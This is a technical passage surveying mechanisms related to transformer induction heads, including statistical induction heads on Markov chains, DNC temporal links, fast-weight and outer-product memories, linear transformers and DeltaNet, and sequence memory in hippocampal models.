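Ten years later, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) gave transformers nearly the same problem. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, they trained small attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Most of their chains had two or three symbols. Every training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the transformer had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

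If *i* has occurred N_i times with a symbol after it, c_ij of those times with *j* after it, and the chain has *k* symbols, the best estimate is:

probability of *j* after *i* = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

This estimate has the same form as the NTM formula. The added numbers differ only because the researchers drew their probabilities from different distributions. In the sequence "2 1 2 2 1 2", the earlier 2s were followed by 1, 2 and 1. The raw frequency of 1 after 2 is 2/3, and the estimate is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.6.

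A two-layer transformer learned to approximate this estimate with the usual induction circuit, whose second layer attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the example, the second layer would divide its attention equally among the three symbols that followed a 2. Adding up the attention on each symbol gives 2/3 for 1 and 1/3 for 2. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it predicts frequencies instead of repeating one earlier continuation.

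The statistical induction head and the NTM's counter can thus produce almost the same predictions in different ways. The NTM adds each new observation to a running total and discards the individual occurrence, so it needs only one row per context, however long the sequence. The transformer keeps all the earlier symbols, labels each with its predecessor and recounts at every prediction. Its memory grows with the text, but the contexts it counts don't have to be chosen in advance.

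Edelman and colleagues also followed how the circuit formed. The transformers first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted each symbol according to its overall frequency in the sequence. After a long plateau, they switched rapidly to predicting each symbol according to how often it had followed the current one. One-layer transformers never made this last transition. The overall frequencies seem to have slowed learning, because transformers learned faster from chains in which those frequencies carried no information, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

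To see why the last step comes late, they analysed a simplified model with one set of parameters for how far back the first layer looks and another for which symbols the second layer matches. At the start, the training signal already favours matching a symbol with itself in the second layer, but in the first layer it mostly favours looking at the current symbol. The advantage of looking one place back becomes clear only after the second layer has begun to match identical symbols. The model also temporarily favours looking back any odd number of places, although only looking back one place is useful, and they found the same pattern in real transformers. The network therefore has to learn a previous-token head, while the NTM's controller starts with a shift it can use.

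This study's evidence consists of attention patterns and comparisons between the transformer's predictions and those of each strategy. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, added interventions. They treated a two-layer transformer as a network of connections between its components, replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered included those of the usual induction circuit, but much of the information ran through the first layer's MLP, which an induction head doesn't strictly need. With minor alterations, transformers restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

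Gibson and colleagues also found that the circuit depends on how varied the training data is. As *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the earlier study assumed unlimited data. Gibson and colleagues instead drew their training sequences from a fixed set of chains with ten symbols each. With only a few chains, the transformer memorized them and used the text to work out which one it was reading. With more chains, it formed a statistical induction head, though in an intermediate range this later gave way to memorization. They found evidence that above a second threshold the induction head remains indefinitely. The NTM's tasks fit this pattern, since every sequence had new random contents and there was nothing to memorize.

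The closest comparison to the NTM's five-bit contexts is transformers trained on longer dependencies. D'Angelo and colleagues built a circuit by hand that handles these dependencies with one first-layer head for each preceding symbol. Consistent with this, Edelman and colleagues found that models with three heads per layer learned to use the last two symbols, while models with one head did no better than if they had used only the last symbol.

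Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, obtained a different result after training for long enough. Their two-layer transformers with one head per layer learned dependencies on four preceding symbols, and three-layer ones learned dependencies on eight, the most they tested. They proved that attention-only transformers can collect longer contexts efficiently by adding layers. The first layer combines each symbol with its neighbour, the next combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. They also proved that a standard transformer needs only three layers with one head each, using layer normalization, an operation that rescales the vectors. This shows that a small transformer can handle contexts as long as those in the NTM task, but not that their trained networks used this construction.

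### Memory networks that search more than once

Another kind of memory network searches its memory several times before answering. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, call each search a hop. Their network stores every sentence of a short text as a key vector m_i and a value vector c_i, and turns the question into a query *u*. One hop computes:

p_i = softmax of u·m_i over all the sentences

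o = sum of p_i c_i

new u = u + o

The next hop searches with the new *u*. Suppose the text is "John is in the playground. John picked up the football", and the question is where the football is. The first hop can match "football" and retrieve the second sentence, which adds John to the query. The second hop can then match "John" and retrieve the first sentence, which gives his location as the playground.

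In a transformer this would be Q-composition, since the result of one lookup becomes part of the query for the next. Adding *o* to *u* also resembles how attention heads add their output to the residual stream. However, the usual induction circuit depends on K-composition, which changes the keys, whereas a hop changes only the query.

A hop could still help the network shift from one sentence to the next when reading from memory. The network can add a vector to each stored sentence to encode its position in the text. If the first hop retrieved this vector for sentence 3, the second could search for sentence 4, as in pointer arithmetic. The football question does not require this shift, because the two sentences share a word and the network can link them by content. Chained lookups therefore provide part of what an induction circuit needs, but the shift depends on how the network represents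 position and whether it learns to move that position forward.

### Links from one memory row to the next

The NTM's shift reaches the next item in a sequence only if that item is in the neighbouring row. If the write head jumps to another part of the memory, the network can no longer recover the order. The NTM also has no way to free rows it no longer needs or to prevent blocks of data from overlapping. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, addressed these problems with the differentiable neural computer (DNC), which finds unused rows for new data and records the order in which it writes to rows, wherever they are.

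The record of the order is a temporal link matrix, L. An entry L[i, j] close to 1 means that the network wrote to row *i* directly after row *j*. To keep this up to date, the DNC also has a vector *p*, which shows where it last wrote. If w_t is the write weighting at time *t*, then:

p_t = (1 − sum of the entries of w_t) × p_(t−1) + w_t

L_t[i, j] = (1 − w_t[i] − w_t[j]) × L_(t−1)[i, j] + w_t[i] × p_(t−1)[j]

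The first term of the second formula removes old links to and from a row when the network writes to it again. The second term adds a link from the previously written row to the current one. The entries for *i* = *j* stay at zero, so no row links to itself.

A read head moves forward by multiplying L by its previous weights. For example, suppose the DNC writes a to row 4, b to row 1 and c to row 3. Then L[1, 4] and L[3, 1] are 1, and the other entries are 0. If a content lookup finds a in row 4, multiplying by L moves the focus to row 1, where b is. Multiplying by the transpose of L moves the focus backward. At each time step, a read head mixes a step back, a content lookup and a step forward in proportions that the controller sets.

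A DNC can therefore match, shift and copy any item in its memory. It matches at one time step and shifts at the next, because the shift starts from where the head last read. The shift happens at reading but relies on links that the DNC recorded at storage. The DNC keeps these links between rows in a separate matrix, whereas a previous-token head puts the same information in the successor's own vector.

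Graves and colleagues tested whether these links matter by training DNCs, with and without the link matrix, to copy lists of up to 100 random vectors. They used a feedforward controller so that the network couldn't store the list in its own state. Across 20 runs of each version, the networks with links learned a copying procedure that worked on longer lists, while those without links could not easily solve the task. This is stronger evidence for the shift than the NTM paper offers, because it comes from removing the mechanism. But the experiment doesn't test the match, because copying a list from the beginning doesn't require finding an earlier occurrence of the current item.

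A DNC used both temporal links and content lookup to follow routes on a map of the London Underground. The network received the connections in no particular order, followed by a starting station and a list of lines, and had to name the stations along the way. It was right 98.8% of the time on random seven-step routes. The network wrote each connection to a separate memory row. One read head then followed the temporal links to recover the list of lines in order, while another used content lookup to find the connections.

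The researchers trained a simple classifier to translate the stored vectors and keys back into stations and lines. At the last step of one route, the key held a starting station and a line but no destination. It matched a row that held the complete connection, with Tottenham Court Road as the destination. The content lookup didn't need a shift, because the answer was in the matching row. The head that moved forward was reading out the instructions in order. The example shows that a trained DNC uses matches and forward links, but not that it combines them as an induction head does.

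The DNC also answered questions about short texts better than earlier networks. On 20 types of question, including ones like the football example, a single DNC had a mean error of 3.8%, compared with 7.5% for an end-to-end memory network, the best earlier network trained on all the types together. The DNC received the text word by word, while the memory network received whole sentences. Some of these questions require combining facts, but we can't tell from good answers which combination of lookups and links produced them.

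A more recent design moves a pointer without reading the stored data. *Plug, Play, and Generalize* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives every memory row an explicit binary address, and a small recurrent network learns to change one address into the next. On algorithmic tasks, this method got 68.2% of the output tokens right on average, against 56.3% for the best alternative. It works well for lists longer than those in training, because the rule for adding one does not depend on what the list contains. However, the pointer doesn't match content. In one of its modes, the network uses the contents of the row it has reached to search for related rows, so the content lookup comes after the move instead of before it.

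### The comparison with the hippocampus

Graves and colleagues chose the DNC's mechanisms mainly for computational reasons, but they also saw parallels with the hippocampus. The DNC can store something after a single exposure, which they compared to the rapid strengthening of connections between neurons in two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. They compared its use of unused memory rows for new information to the way another part, the dentate gyrus, may keep memories separate by letting only a few neurons respond to each.

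Their evidence for the temporal links came from free recall, in which people hear or read a list and then name its items in any order. People tend to recall the items in the order they learned them. The researchers attributed this tendency to the hippocampus and saw some similarity between their links and the temporal context model, a theory in which the list itself creates the context that guides storage and recall.

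The behaviour is similar, since a DNC that follows its links forward will also recall a list in order. But the link matrix makes a step back as easy as a step forward, so any preference for going forward would have to come from what the controller learned. The links also connect only rows that the network wrote one after the other, so the DNC has to take two steps to reach an item two places further on. The paper does not compare the DNC's recall with human data, so the resemblance remains an analogy.

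Greydanus (2017) compared a differentiable neural computer (DNC) with human memory in an informal blog post, *Differentiable Memory and the Brain*. He built a DNC, trained it on free recall and ran 5,000 trials. People are more likely to recall items from the beginning and end of a list than from the middle. The DNC showed the same two effects, but they were almost negligible by comparison. Greydanus suspected that the DNC forgets much less than people do.

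His experiment measured which parts of the list the DNC recalled, but the comparison in the DNC paper is about the order of recall. A direct test would count how often the DNC moves from each item to the next one on the list, and how often it moves backwards or skips ahead. It would also have to let the DNC recall the items in any order during training, because a network trained to repeat lists in sequence would tend to recall them in that order whether or not its memory resembled the hippocampus.

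## Fast weights and outer-product memory

The Neural Turing Machine and the DNC keep each stored vector in its own row. An older kind of memory adds everything it stores into a single matrix. Reading from it is equivalent to attention without the softmax, and if each item is stored with the preceding item as its key, the memory performs induction.

### Adding pairs into one matrix

To store a value v under a key k, the memory multiplies them as a column times a row. The result, the outer product v kᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row *r* and column *s* is v_r × k_s. The memory M is the sum of these matrices over all the stored pairs:

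M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

To recall something, the memory multiplies M by a query q:

Mq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_n(k_n·q)

The memory returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the query k₂ returns exactly v₂. If the keys overlap, the result can also include contributions from other values.

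In their review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) trace this memory to work by Steinbuch and Piske in 1963, Willshaw and colleagues in 1969 and Kohonen in 1972. In neural terms, M is a set of connections from input neurons to output neurons. Adding v kᵀ strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, much as Donald Hebb proposed in 1949.

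If each stored pattern is both key and value, the memory is auto-associative and completes a pattern from part of it. If the value differs from the key, the memory is hetero-associative and can return, for example, the next item in a sequence.

### One network that writes another's weights

An ordinary neural network's connection strengths, or weights, stay fixed after training, but fast weights keep changing as the network processes input, so they can serve as short-term memory. McCulloch and Pitts considered alterable connections in 1943 but proposed replacing them with loops of neurons that could have the same effect.

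Christoph von der Malsburg took up fast weights in 1981 as a way to bind variables to values. In his proposal, the effective strength of a connection is a slow weight multiplied by a fast one. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added the two weights instead, and used them to study how a network relearns old material. They trained both sets of weights by gradient descent, with a higher learning rate for the fast ones. No network learned how to change the fast weights in either model.

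Jürgen Schmidhuber, then in Munich, built networks that did. He described them in a 1991 report and in the paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, which followed in 1992. A slow network reads the input and computes changes to the weights of a second, fast network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, write one version as follows:

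a = W_a x and b = W_b x

new W = σ(W + a bᵀ)

y = W x

Here x is the current input, W_a and W_b are the slow weights, W is the matrix of fast weights and σ is an activation function. In today's terms, b is the key, a is the value and x is the query. Gradient descent trains W_a and W_b, so the slow network learns what to store and under what key. Earlier outer-product memories used fixed rules to store patterns that the experimenter supplied.

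Schmidhuber hoped the method would save storage, since a single weight might hold what would otherwise need a unit of a recurrent network. He tested it on two tasks with unknown time delays, one of which required temporarily binding a variable to a value. A recurrent version followed in 1993, in a paper that already used the phrase "internal spotlights of attention".

### Attention without the softmax

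Schlag and colleagues show what happens if an attention head skips the softmax and weights each value by its raw score. Its output is then

y = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_n(k_n·q)

which is the formula for recall from an outer-product memory. The head can compute it by keeping a list of keys and values and comparing the query with each key. It can also multiply the values by the keys first, add up the results in a matrix and discard the list. The answer is the same either way.

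However, the list and the matrix differ in storage: in a head with 64 dimensions, the list grows by 128 numbers per token, while the matrix always has 64 × 64, or 4,096. After 32 tokens, the list is as large as the matrix. Without the softmax, both give the same output, so the growing list has no advantage. Irie and Gershman conclude that a transformer benefits from keeping everything only because of the softmax.

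The softmax blocks the rearrangement because it weights each value by e^(k·q), which a finite calculation cannot separate into a part for the key and a part for the query. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced this weight with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. Their linear transformer keeps a matrix M and a running total z:

M = sum of v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ and z = sum of φ(k_j)

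y = M φ(q) / (z·φ(q))

Dividing by z·φ(q) makes the attention weights add up to one. Schlag and colleagues point out that, apart from this division, the calculation is the same as in a fast weight network. The time needed for each new token no longer depends on the length of the text.

The disadvantage is interference. A space with 64 dimensions has room for only 64 vectors at right angles to each other, so a head that stores more pairs will return mixtures. Two random vectors of length one in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.125 in size, so the matrix memory gives an unrelated key about an eighth of the weight of an exact match. If a softmax head scales an exact match to a score of 5, as in the toy induction head, the unrelated key gets about 1/79 of the weight of the exact match. Linear transformers do predict clearly worse than ordinary ones, according to Irie and Gershman.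 Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, also use the signal-to-noise ratio of retrieval to explain why the softmax works so well.

### Shifting the key

Let x_i be the vector for the token at position *i*. Suppose a memory stores each token as the value and the token before it as the key:

M = x₂x₁ᵀ + x₃x₂ᵀ + … + x_n x_(n−1)ᵀ

If A then comes up again, multiplying M by its vector gives

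M x_A = sum of x_i (x_(i−1)·x_A)

With one-hot vectors, the dot product is 1 where the preceding token was A and 0 everywhere else, so the memory returns the sum of the vectors for all the tokens that have followed A. The dot product does the matching, and returning the value does the copying. The shift happens at storage, because each token is stored with its predecessor as the key.

The text "a b c a d" contains four such pairs: b after a, c after b, a after c, and d after a. Their outer products add up to this matrix:

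| Value | Key a | Key b | Key c | Key d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by *a* returns its first column, *b* + *d*. An induction head would also favour *b* and *d* equally.

Each entry is the number of times one token has followed another. Jelinek and colleagues kept the same counts in their 1991 speech-recognition cache. If the memory divides by z, as a linear transformer does, the answer becomes half b and half d, which are the cache's frequencies for the words that have followed the most recent word. With learned vectors instead of one-hot ones, similar tokens would share part of their counts.

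If the memory stores each token under itself instead, M is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ. The query a then returns 2a, because a has occurred twice. Similarly, a transformer without a previous-token head repeats the current token.

### Overwriting an old pair

Adding new pairs forever eventually overloads a matrix of fixed size, and it also leaves outdated pairs in place. Schlag and colleagues therefore changed the way their network writes to memory. Before storing a pair, it looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, and it stores only the difference:

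new M = M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

The network computes β, the strength of the update, from the current input. The update follows the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960 for training networks, and the resulting model is called DeltaNet.

With β = 1 and the same shifted keys, the text "a b c a d" first puts b under a. When d arrives, the memory looks up a, finds b, and adds (d − b)aᵀ. The old answer cancels out, so the query a now returns d alone. Other rules give other mixtures:

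| How the memory is updated | Answer to the query a after "a b c a d" |
|---|---|
| Addition | b + d |
| Addition, divided by the total | 0.5 b + 0.5 d |
| Addition, with everything fading by 10% per token | 0.73 b + d |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | 0.25 b + 0.5 d |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | d |

Like method M, full overwriting copies what followed the most recent occurrence, but it uses a context of only one token. It therefore has the same weakness on random sources, where it relies on a single earlier outcome. With a smaller β, the memory averages over several occurrences but adapts more slowly when the continuation really has changed.

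Each delta-rule update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error between v and Mk. Induction can therefore also be viewed as the network training a small model, M, while it reads. The key is the preceding token and the value is the current one, so M learns to predict each token from the one before it. Irie and Gershman describe fast weight networks in general as a slow network training a fast one.

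Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed simple addition in language modelling, reinforcement learning in games and other tasks. Many other recent designs differ mainly in how the matrix fades. For example, RetNet uses a constant rate, while Mamba2 computes a rate from the input. Combining fading with the delta rule seems to help in language modelling, but Irie and Gershman found in unpublished work that fading made results worse in some games.

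### Recall by completing a pattern

Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues tested a fast-weight memory on a form of associative recall in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016). They gave the network a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c", which contains letter-digit pairs, two question marks and a query letter. The network had to output the digit paired with the query letter, here 9. The pairings change from string to string, so the network has to get them from the string itself.

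Their network is an ordinary RNN with an extra matrix A, which it updates at every step from its hidden state h:

A_t = λA_(t−1) + η h_t h_tᵀ

The constant λ makes old memories fade, and η sets the strength of new ones. At the next step, the network computes a preliminary state from the new input and its previous state, multiplies it by A, and uses the result to settle on a final state. If h is the preliminary state, the memory contributes

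A_t h = η × sum of λ^(t−i) h_i (h_i·h)

This is attention over all the earlier hidden states, without a softmax and with less weight on older ones. Ba and colleagues pointed out the connection in 2016, a year before the transformer. For short sequences, a program can store the states instead of building the matrix.

They compared the network with three others. One was an IRNN, a plain recurrent network whose recurrent weights start as the identity matrix. The others were an LSTM and an associative LSTM, which has a different kind of associative memory. The percentages of wrong answers were:

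| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRNN | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Associative LSTM | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

A network with an error rate of about 60% had learned very little about the pairings. If the digits are independent, picking one of the four in the string at random is wrong 67.5% of the time. The smallest network with fast weights did about as well as an LSTM with 50 units.

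Comparing networks with the same number of units somewhat favors the fast-weight network. An LSTM with 20 units has 40 numbers that change as it reads, while the fast-weight network has its 20 units and a 20 × 20 matrix. With 100 units, all four networks nearly or completely solved the task, so recalling four pairs does not require an associative memory. NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews alongside it. One reviewer worried that the advantage was mostly for small networks, and another asked how performance would change with sequence length.

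#### What the memory stores

This network's matrix is a sum of outer products h hᵀ, so each hidden state is both key and value, and the memory is auto-associative. The network therefore doesn't store the digit under the letter, even though the string has the form A B … A. It can still find the 9 because the recurrence carries the letter forward while the digit comes in, so the hidden state after "c9" can contain both characters.

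Suppose the network keeps each letter until it has read the following digit, then clears both. Its successive states would be c, c + 9, k, k + 8 and so on. When c returns as the query, it matches the states c and c + 9. If we ignore fading, the memory returns their sum, 2c + 9, and the output layer only has to pick out the digit.

The clearing matters because if every state held the last two characters, the states after "9k8" would include 9 + k and k + 8. The query k would match both and return the digit before it as well as the one after it. An auto-associative memory has no built-in direction, so the slow weights have to learn to mix each letter with the right neighbour. This is fairly easy when letters and digits alternate, but ordinary text has no such pattern.

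A different query, 9, would distinguish this memory from one with shifted keys. In the toy network, querying with 9 returns c + 9, which recovers the letter before 9. A memory made of x_i x_(i−1)ᵀ would return k, the next character. An induction head also retrieves only the token that comes next.

Grave and colleagues' neural cache, also from 2016, is hetero-associative because it stores each hidden state with the word that came next, so matching a stored state retrieves the following word. In the fast-weight network, the recurrence has to combine the letter and the digit in one state. This partly performs the function of a previous-token head, but it doesn't produce a separate key.

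This account follows from the formula. Ba and colleagues measured errors, and a reviewer suggested that they show an actual fast weight matrix. That would be a start, but a stronger test would be to remove the letter's trace from the state after each digit and see whether recall failed.

Ba and colleagues saw their work mainly as a contribution to neuroscience and cognitive science, because connections in the brain change at many speeds. A reviewer objected that they had not compared the model with any neural or psychological data. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) has since argued that the hippocampus and neocortex might divide the work of a key-value memory, but describes its connections to AI as speculative for now.

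### Who invented what

Schmidhuber has described his 1991 network as an unnormalized linear transformer, which would mean a kind of transformer existed 26 years before the architecture of that name. The algebra supports much of this. A linear transformer without the division by z stores and recalls the way his network did, and his network used gradient descent to learn what to store. Schmidhuber co-wrote the 2021 paper that makes the case, and Irie is an author of both that paper and the later review, so these are not independent judgements. But anyone can check the derivation, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with first showing the equivalence.

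The match is not exact even for the linear version. In Schlag and colleagues' formulation, the older network uses its input directly as the query, whereas a transformer has separate weights for queries. The older network also applies an activation function to the whole matrix.

Outer-product memories predate 1991. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge the long history of such memories and base their claim of novelty on the learning. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra that connects the matrix to attention back to 1964, when Aizerman and colleagues used it to rewrite the perceptron, an early neural network, as comparisons with its training examples. Ba and colleagues proposed a method that, they wrote, the 1987 and 1993 papers had not implemented.

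The main reply to Schmidhuber is that the transformer has other important parts. In *Five Months in Munich*, an essay on the 1991 claims, akmaier lists the scaled dot product, multiple heads, positional information, normalization, a training recipe and calculations that suit modern hardware. In akmaier's view, the 2017 paper's achievement was to find a combination of these that worked on real text. akmaier also credits Schmidhuber with the early language of attention, and notes that Schmidhuber sees a precedent for positional information in his own 1991 work.

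The argument extends to attention in general. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* recounts that Schmidhuber responded at once when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about the origins of attention. Dzmitry Bahdanau, the first author of the 2014 translation paper, was more modest about his own part and told Karpathy that he had not foreseen attention as the core operation of a network.

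Schmidhuber has a strong claim to having invented learned outer-product memory, but a weaker claim to the transformer, because softmax alone makes a head much better at picking one item out of many. In the history of induction heads, even the strong claim covers only storage and lookup. If outer-product memory and attention were exactly equivalent, that still would not determine which key-value pairs a network stores.

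### Where the shifted key comes from

In both an attention layer and Schmidhuber's network, the key and value at each step come from the same input vector. If this vector encodes only the current token, replacing the softmax or changing the update rule can't produce a shifted key. The input must already contain information about the previous token.

Some experiments avoid the problem by putting the items that belong together in the same input. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues, who chose the weights of a one-layer fast weight network by hand so that it would learn a linear function from examples. Each input vector contains both an example z and its answer f(z), so the network doesn't have to shift one to line it up with the other. The network uses z as the key and, apart from the sign and a small correction, f(z) as the value. Its matrix then holds what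 one step of gradient descent on those examples would have learned.

In text, the token B that follows A arrives one step later, when A is no longer the current input. Irie and Gershman call this arrangement delayed feedback and note that next-token prediction is a case of it. To store B under A, the network must keep A available for one more step.

A previous-token head in a lower layer can do this, and the layer above it can then build the matrix of shifted pairs even without a softmax. A recurrent state can also carry the trace, as in the network of Ba and colleagues. Models of the hippocampus can use delayed connections, and some recent recurrent models give each step access to the last few tokens. The equivalence between fast weights and attention does not determine which of these mechanisms a model uses.

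### The induction circuit as three trained memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, found outer-product memories in another part of the transformer, its trained weights. These memories hold the associations that make the procedure work. Because the trained weights stay fixed while the transformer reads, a token pair such as "a was followed by b" exists only in the keys and values it computes from the text.

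Bietti and colleagues generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, using 65 characters. Each sequence had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same output character within that sequence. The output characters were chosen anew for each sequence, so a model could predict them reliably only by using what had followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted the output correctly more than 99% of the time if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer transformer was correct about 55% of the time.

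To see what the weights had learned, they simplified the model. They gave every token and position a fixed random vector, which makes the vectors nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and left only a few matrices to train. They then wrote down three outer-product memories that together would form an induction circuit:

| Trained matrix | What each stored pair links | Step |
|---|---|---|
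| First-layer attention | A position and the position before it | Shift |
| Second-layer attention | A token and its label as a preceding token | Match |
| Second-layer output | The token attended to and that token's logit | Copy |

The label in the second row comes from the first layer, which multiplies the vector for a by a fixed random matrix and adds the product at the next position. The product is nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so "this token is a" and "the previous token was a" remain distinguishable when the stream holds both.

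To check a trained matrix against this design, they multiplied it by each stored input and counted how often the strongest response was the intended one. The trained matrices came close to the design, and prediction accuracy rose as they approached it. When the model also had to learn ordinary letter-pair statistics, the match became slightly worse late in training, apparently because the layer that holds those statistics had begun to use the induction head's output.

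This model stores the shift as a list of entries, each linking one position to the one before. A sequence of 256 characters needs 255 entries. The model learned the entries for the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones, probably because a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence, where the previous-token head is most useful. By contrast, the rotation that moves a sinusoidal position embedding forward by one works the same way at every position.

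Matching also relies on stored facts here. When every sequence used the same triggers, the induction head responded only to those triggers, although the output characters were new each time. It took longer to learn when the triggers varied, but it then responded to any repeated character. An induction head can therefore handle a pair it has never seen, provided that training has taught it to match the first member with itself. CopyNet doesn't have to learn this match because its program compares the words directly.

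The three memories also formed in a fixed order. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix at its random starting values, the attention matrices learned nothing. The output matrix could learn its associations while attention was still spread evenly over the text, because the correct output character is always in the context and other characters may not be. The second layer could then learn which tokens to match, and the first layer could learn to look one place back. For a simplified setting, they proved that three steps of gradient descent are enough, one for each matrix, with the previous-token memory learned last.

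## Sequence memory in models of the hippocampus

A memory can store B under A only if A is still available when B arrives. Researchers who modelled the hippocampus had to solve this problem too, because the hippocampus helps people and animals remember episodes, which are series of events. They began decades before the transformer, and several of their models, when cued with an item, recall what followed it.

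The neurons in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, connect extensively to one another. In 1971, David Marr proposed that such connections let the hippocampus complete patterns. When an event activates a group of neurons, the connections within the group grow stronger, so activating part of the group later brings back the rest. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) describes CA3 as a single memory of this kind that can link a place with an object in one trial.

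Such an auto-associative memory matches and copies but doesn't shift.

### Connections from one pattern to the next

A network can store the order of a sequence by strengthening the connections from the neurons active at one moment to those active at the next. In 1972, Shun'ichi Amari analysed networks that learn sequences this way. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) combined such connections with pattern completion.

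His network consists of neurons that are either on or off. Each one checks its inputs at random times and switches on if their sum is above a threshold. Let x_i^k be +1 if neuron *i* is on in pattern *k* and −1 if it is off. The network then has two sets of connections:

holding connection from *j* to *i* = sum of x_i^k x_j^k over all patterns *k*

successor connection from *j* to *i* = λ × sum of x_i^(k+1) x_j^k over all patterns *k* that have a successor

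The holding connections are equally strong in both directions and pull the network towards the nearest stored pattern. The successor connections run one way, from the neurons of A to the neurons of B, and λ sets their strength. These connections are the outer-product memory with shifted keys, so the shift happens when the patterns are stored.

With λ carefully adjusted, Hopfield's network stayed near one pattern for a while and then moved to the next. But he couldn't get it to produce sequences of more than four patterns, and it didn't follow even the short ones faithfully. One likely reason is that the neurons switch at different times. While some are still in pattern A, others have reached B and are already pushing the network towards C, so the patterns blur together.

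In 1986, David Kleinfeld, and separately Haim Sompolinsky and Ido Kanter, proposed making the successor connections slower than the holding connections. Suppose the network has just moved from A to B, the patterns don't overlap, and λ is 1.5:

| Moment | Holding connections | Successor connections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after B appears | 1 for B | 1.5 for B, from the delayed signal of A | B stays |
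| After the delay | 1 for B | 1.5 for C, from the delayed signal of B | C replaces B |

The delay gives every neuron time to settle into B before the push towards C begins. The delay can also create the successor connections. If A's signal reaches other neurons only when B is active, a rule that strengthens connections between coinciding signals will link A to B. A previous-token head has a similar effect in a transformer.

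The limit of four patterns therefore came from Hopfield's network, not from one-way connections. In *Characteristics of sequential activity in networks with temporally asymmetric Hebbian learning*, Gillett, Pereira and Brunel calculated how many random patterns a network with such connections can store in order, and simulated the process with spiking neurons.

### Two sequences that share an item

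Suppose a network has learned the sequences A B C and D B E. The neurons that represent B have connections to both C and E. If recall starts at A, the network reaches B, where the connections favor C and E equally.

William Levy addressed this problem in *A sequence predicting CA3 is a flexible associator* (1996) with a model of CA3 that he presents as minimal but biologically plausible. He treats even spatial navigation as sequence prediction, since each place leads to the next.

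The model's neurons are sparsely and randomly connected. Some fire because the current item activates them directly, and others because they receive signals from neurons that were active a moment before. A connection grows stronger when the neuron that sends the signal fires just before the one that receives it. Over repeated presentations, some neurons start to fire only during a particular part of a particular sequence. Levy called them local context neurons.

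In the example, B would activate the same input neurons in both sequences, but one group of context neurons after A and another after D. The first group forms connections to C, and the second to E. If B's input neurons and each context group count equally, C gets a support of 2 and E a support of 1 when recall starts at A, and the reverse when it starts at D. If the cue is B alone, neither context group is active, so C and E remain tied.

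Levy's network stores context in the same neurons that store the sequence. Minai and colleagues instead used a separate random network whose activity depends on the path taken so far. *Probabilistic associative learning suffices for learning the temporal structure of multiple sequences* describes this as effective but notes that it requires an extra layer to keep track of the past.

### A buffer that repeats recent items

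Synapses in the hippocampus can strengthen through long-term potentiation, but only if the receiving neuron becomes active within about 100 to 200 milliseconds of the sending one. Successive real events are often seconds apart. Ole Jensen and John Lisman proposed in 1996 that a short-term buffer bridges this gap. *Storage, Recall, and Novelty Detection of Sequences by the Hippocampus* (Lisman and Otmakhova, 2001) explains how the buffer would work.

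The buffer relies on two rhythms in the hippocampus. The slow theta rhythm has 5 to 10 cycles per second, and each cycle contains about seven cycles of the faster gamma rhythm. After A, B and C have occurred, the neurons for each item fire in turn, one item per gamma cycle, and the series repeats in every theta cycle. A and B may have occurred seconds apart, but their neurons fire about 25 milliseconds apart, close enough for long-term potentiation to link them.

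The link is directional because synaptic potentiation is much stronger when the sending neuron fires first. C fires about 50 milliseconds after A, so A also forms a weaker connection to C. In Jensen and Lisman's simulation, the network received the first two items of a learned sequence and recalled the rest in order.

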